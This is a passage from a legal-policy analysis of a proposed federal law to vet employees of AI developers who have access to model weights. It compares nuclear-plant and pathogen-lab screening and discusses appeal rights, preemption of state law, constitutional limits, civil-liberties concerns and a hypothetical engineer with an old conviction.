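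If the government published the list, a developer could ask an engineer whether he had taken money from any organization on it. The answer is yes or no, and bank records can confirm it. The question applies equally to people born in the United States. Lyons gives the example of Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard who, Lyons says, received $50,000 a month from a university linked to the Chinese military. A federal jury convicted Lieber in 2021 of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences, not of taking the money.

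A foreign service could respond by paying through organizations that are not on the list. Lyons himself notes that researchers often don't know that the Chinese government is behind the organization recruiting them, so they would not be taking its money knowingly. The list would also miss an engineer who receives no money and acts because officials have threatened his parents.

A statute could catch some of these cases by requiring applicants to disclose foreign employment, income and business interests to the agency, and by disqualifying anyone who deliberately lies on the form. Securities law already treats certain false statements to regulators as grounds for disqualification.

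The form would have to state precisely what people must disclose. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with concealing ties to China from the Department of Energy. They dropped the case a year later, after learning that the department had not required him to disclose those ties.

Disclosure and designation do not settle what to do about people whose ties are lawful and fully declared but still worrying. Someone has to judge each of these people individually, and the financial mandates contain no guidance on how to do that.

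### Nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens

Two other federal screening systems look beyond convictions. One comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 access rule, which required power-plant operators to check a worker's identity, employment, credit, reputation and criminal history before allowing unescorted entry to protected areas. Workers also had to take a psychological assessment, and supervisors and colleagues had to report worrying behaviour. Operators had to repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years.

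The plant operator made the final judgment about whether a worker was trustworthy and reliable, but the rule limited the operator's discretion. For example, an operator could not refuse access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal. It also had to give any worker it refused the reasons, accept further information and arrange an independent internal review.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress created a screening system for laboratories that handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. The FBI checks each person who needs access. Grounds for automatic refusal include a felony conviction and, for anyone who is not a permanent resident, nationality of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism. China is not on that list. The government may also refuse someone whom a law-enforcement or intelligence agency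 reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power. An approval lasts at most three years.

The select-agent system fits AI developers better in one respect, because the government makes the decision and the laboratory does not need to see the intelligence behind it. This would solve the problem that Lyons raises about ICRAA without requiring a company's personnel department to do counterintelligence work. One agency would also apply the same list of crimes to everyone, which would prevent the mistake J.P. Morgan and Citigroup made when they checked staff against the wrong list.

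Nuclear plants are the better model for monitoring employees after they are hired. A person may acquire debts, a foreign business or a grievance years after passing the first check, and colleagues may notice the change before it appears in any database. An AI statute could have the government decide who gets access and the company watch for later changes. The FBI already has a service, Rap Back, that notifies authorized users when a person whose fingerprints it holds is arrested.

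Both systems restrict access to particular places or materials rather than banning people from the whole industry. At a nuclear plant, someone without clearance can enter with an escort. An AI developer could similarly let an engineer who was refused full access run experiments on a model through a monitored system that prevents copying. He would keep his job, so the agency could be more cautious in doubtful cases.

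### Appeals against secret evidence

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was general manager of a private company that made equipment for the armed forces. He lost his job after the government withdrew his security clearance, partly on the basis of statements from people he could not question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure, but it did not decide whether they could.

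Congress later authorized something similar for select agents. A person refused access can ask for a review, but the government may rely on evidence it withholds from them if disclosure could harm national security or an investigation.

The FRONTIER Act is more generous to companies. If the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspends a model, the developer can apply for a hearing and must receive a decision within 30 days. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence is adequate. A vetting statute could hardly give every engineer the full file, because that would show a spy what investigators knew. It could guarantee an unclassified summary, a deadline for the decision, and a lawyer with a security clearance who could read the rest of the file and argue for the engineer.

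The statute should also allow appeals to a court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the government's reasons for denying a security clearance. If Congress said nothing about appeals, the government would probably argue that decisions about access to model weights should also be exempt from review.

Consent to employ someone with a conviction could work much as it does at the FDIC. Either the person or the employer could apply, so the person could seek consent even if the company was reluctant to. As in the securities industry, a plan for close supervision could count in the person's favour.

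### Penalties

Section 19's maximum fine of $1 million a day is in line with current AI proposals. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would set the same daily maximum for breaches of its transparency rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

The offense a company is fined for matters more than the size of the fine. A statute can fine a company for giving model weights to someone without clearance, because access logs can prove it. If the statute also fined the company for trusting a cleared person who turned out to be a spy, its safest course would be to reject anyone with relatives in China. The company should therefore owe nothing for relying in good faith on the agency's clearance decision.

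Vetting would cost a start-up proportionally more than it would cost Google. Lyons proposes a tax credit for companies' counter-espionage programmes, which could cover part of the cost.

### Displacing state law

If the government did the vetting, Congress would need to displace very little state law, because ICRAA and California's Fair Chance Act would probably not apply. It might need a clause overriding state law only for companies that hire outside investigators to help with repeat checks. For covered jobs only, the clause could suspend the right to a copy of those reports and the rule against reporting older information. Congress would also have to amend the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act.

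Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticizes the FRONTIER Act because it would displace state laws at once, while the private auditing system meant to oversee developers would take years to set up. A vetting statute could create the same gap. If the federal appeal process did not yet exist when employees lost their right to see reports, they would have no way to correct a mistake.

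Discrimination law needs separate attention because a vetting statute could weaken its protections without displacing any existing law. Title VII does not protect a person who does not meet the requirements of a federal national-security programme on which the job depends. California's employment-discrimination law has an exception for federal security regulations. A developer could therefore cite the new statute to defend rejecting someone who failed the government's check, even if the check mainly affected people of one national origin.

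Congress could limit this effect by adopting the principle that nationality alone does not rule out access. Just Security takes this principle from the rules on exporting military technology.

### Constitutional limits

The Constitution does not restrict a private company that vets its staff by choice, but it would apply if federal law required the vetting. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules requiring private railroads to test workers for drugs, but it treated the tests as government searches.

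A fingerprinting requirement would likely survive a legal challenge. In 1970 a federal appeals court affirmed Weinfeld's decision upholding New York's fingerprinting law for securities workers, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That law covered even staff who never handled securities, so an AI statute that covered only staff with access to model weights would be easier to defend.

The law on questions about a person's life is less certain. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), 28 contract workers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a space research centre, challenged a government background check. The government asked about treatment for recent drug use and invited their references to report anything adverse about their honesty, finances or mental stability. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information, and upheld the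 check.

The Court relied partly on the government's freedom to manage its own operations and partly on the Privacy Act, which limits what federal agencies may disclose. The first reason would carry less weight at a private AI developer, because the government would be regulating someone else's workforce. The second would apply only if the agency held the files, since the Privacy Act does not generally bind private companies. This is another reason to keep the answers out of a company's personnel department.

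Freedom of association also limits what a screening statute can do. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime for Communist Party members to work at designated defence facilities, because it covered passive members as well as active ones, and harmless jobs as well as sensitive ones. A rule that kept anyone with ties to the Chinese Communist Party out of AI companies would invite the same objection. Lyons appears to anticipate this, since his proposed crime depends on taking a benefit and expressly excludes membership and speech.

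Any clause that displaces state law would also have to do so by regulating private parties, because Congress cannot tell state legislatures what to enact. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), when it struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. A clause that gave developers a federal right to commission confidential vetting reports for covered jobs would meet this test, but an order to California to repeal ICRAA would not.

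Congress might prefer to have an industry body run the vetting, as FINRA does for brokerages. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. The court found that a private body probably could not impose such a penalty without government review. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a firm, so it may not extend to decisions about individual employees. A cautious drafter would still have an agency make the decisions, based on the industry body's recommendations.

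### Civil-liberties objections

Critics could object that vetting for foreign influence would in practice be vetting for Chinese ancestry. The usual reply, that the agency would judge conduct instead of origin, answers only part of the objection. The Chinese government can put pressure on someone whose parents live in Shanghai, whatever that person has done. Lyons says Chinese nationals are often the first victims of the system, which coerces them through their families and through exit bans. A review that counts vulnerability to pressure will therefore refuse some people because of what a foreign government might do to them.

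Careful drafting can reduce this problem but not remove it. Limiting the review to a few jobs reduces the number of people affected, and offering monitored access instead of dismissal reduces the harm to each. Lyons also wants researchers under pressure to be able to report it and receive protection instead of prosecution. That would help the employer too, because an engineer who expects to lose his job for reporting a threat will probably keep quiet.

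Congress could also require the agency to publish how many people it refuses, by nationality and reason. The figures would show whether the burden fell mainly on one group, but not how many refusals were mistaken. Congress could set the law to expire unless renewed, as the discussion draft's limits on state AI laws would after three years.

### The risk of losing talent

Another objection is that vetting would drive away the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a MacroPolo count in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, and China actively recruits such researchers.

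These figures show how much American developers depend on foreign talent, but not how many researchers would leave because of a background check. Most would never face the strictest review if it covered only those who can copy weights or disable safeguards. Delay is probably the greater danger, because a researcher with offers from several countries may not wait six months for a decision. The statute would therefore need a deadline and should let people start on other work in the meantime.

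The present uncertainty may also deter people, and the June licensing order to Anthropic increased it. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models altogether, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. A researcher might prefer a known test, with a right of appeal, to the risk of another sudden order. But a statute would offer that security only if it also limited the government's power to issue such orders.

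### An engineer with an old conviction

Suppose an engineer applies in December 2026 for a job in Palo Alto with access to model weights. In the spring of 2017, when he was 25, he used a former colleague's password to copy a customer database and then sold it. A federal court convicted him of felony computer fraud that November and gave him two years' probation. He has stayed out of trouble since.

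Current law does not require the developer to look into his past. If it buys a background report, the report should not mention the conviction, because the case ended more than seven years ago. The developer could still learn of the conviction by asking him after a conditional offer or by having its own staff search federal court records.

The developer would then have to follow the Fair Chance Act's procedure before rejecting him. It could probably justify the rejection, since he once stole data by misusing a password and the job would give him access to something far more valuable. It could also hire him without asking anyone's permission. If the job were in San Francisco, the developer would probably have to ignore his conviction, because a city ordinance generally forbids employers to consider convictions more than seven years old.

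Suppose Congress passes a statute barring people convicted of computer fraud from access to model weights for ten years. The developer sends an applicant's fingerprints to the agency, which finds his conviction even if he conceals it. He cannot have access until the ten years end in November 2027, unless the agency consents.

He applies with a letter from his current employer and a plan from the developer. Under the plan, a colleague must approve each of his requests to move files, and the system records everything he does. While he waits, the developer can employ him on a project that does not involve the weights. The agency also reviews his foreign ties and finds none of concern. If it consents, he can start the job under the plan. If it refuses, he can appeal or wait eleven months for the bar to expire.

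A seven-year limit like the one in Section 19 would have ended the bar in 2024, but he might be worse off than he is today. California's Fair Chance Act would no longer apply, because federal law would require a criminal check for the job. The developer could reject him over the old conviction without the notice, assessment or five days to reply that he has now. To prevent this, Congress could require developers to follow the state procedure whenever a conviction does not trigger the federal bar, as New York City already requires of banks.
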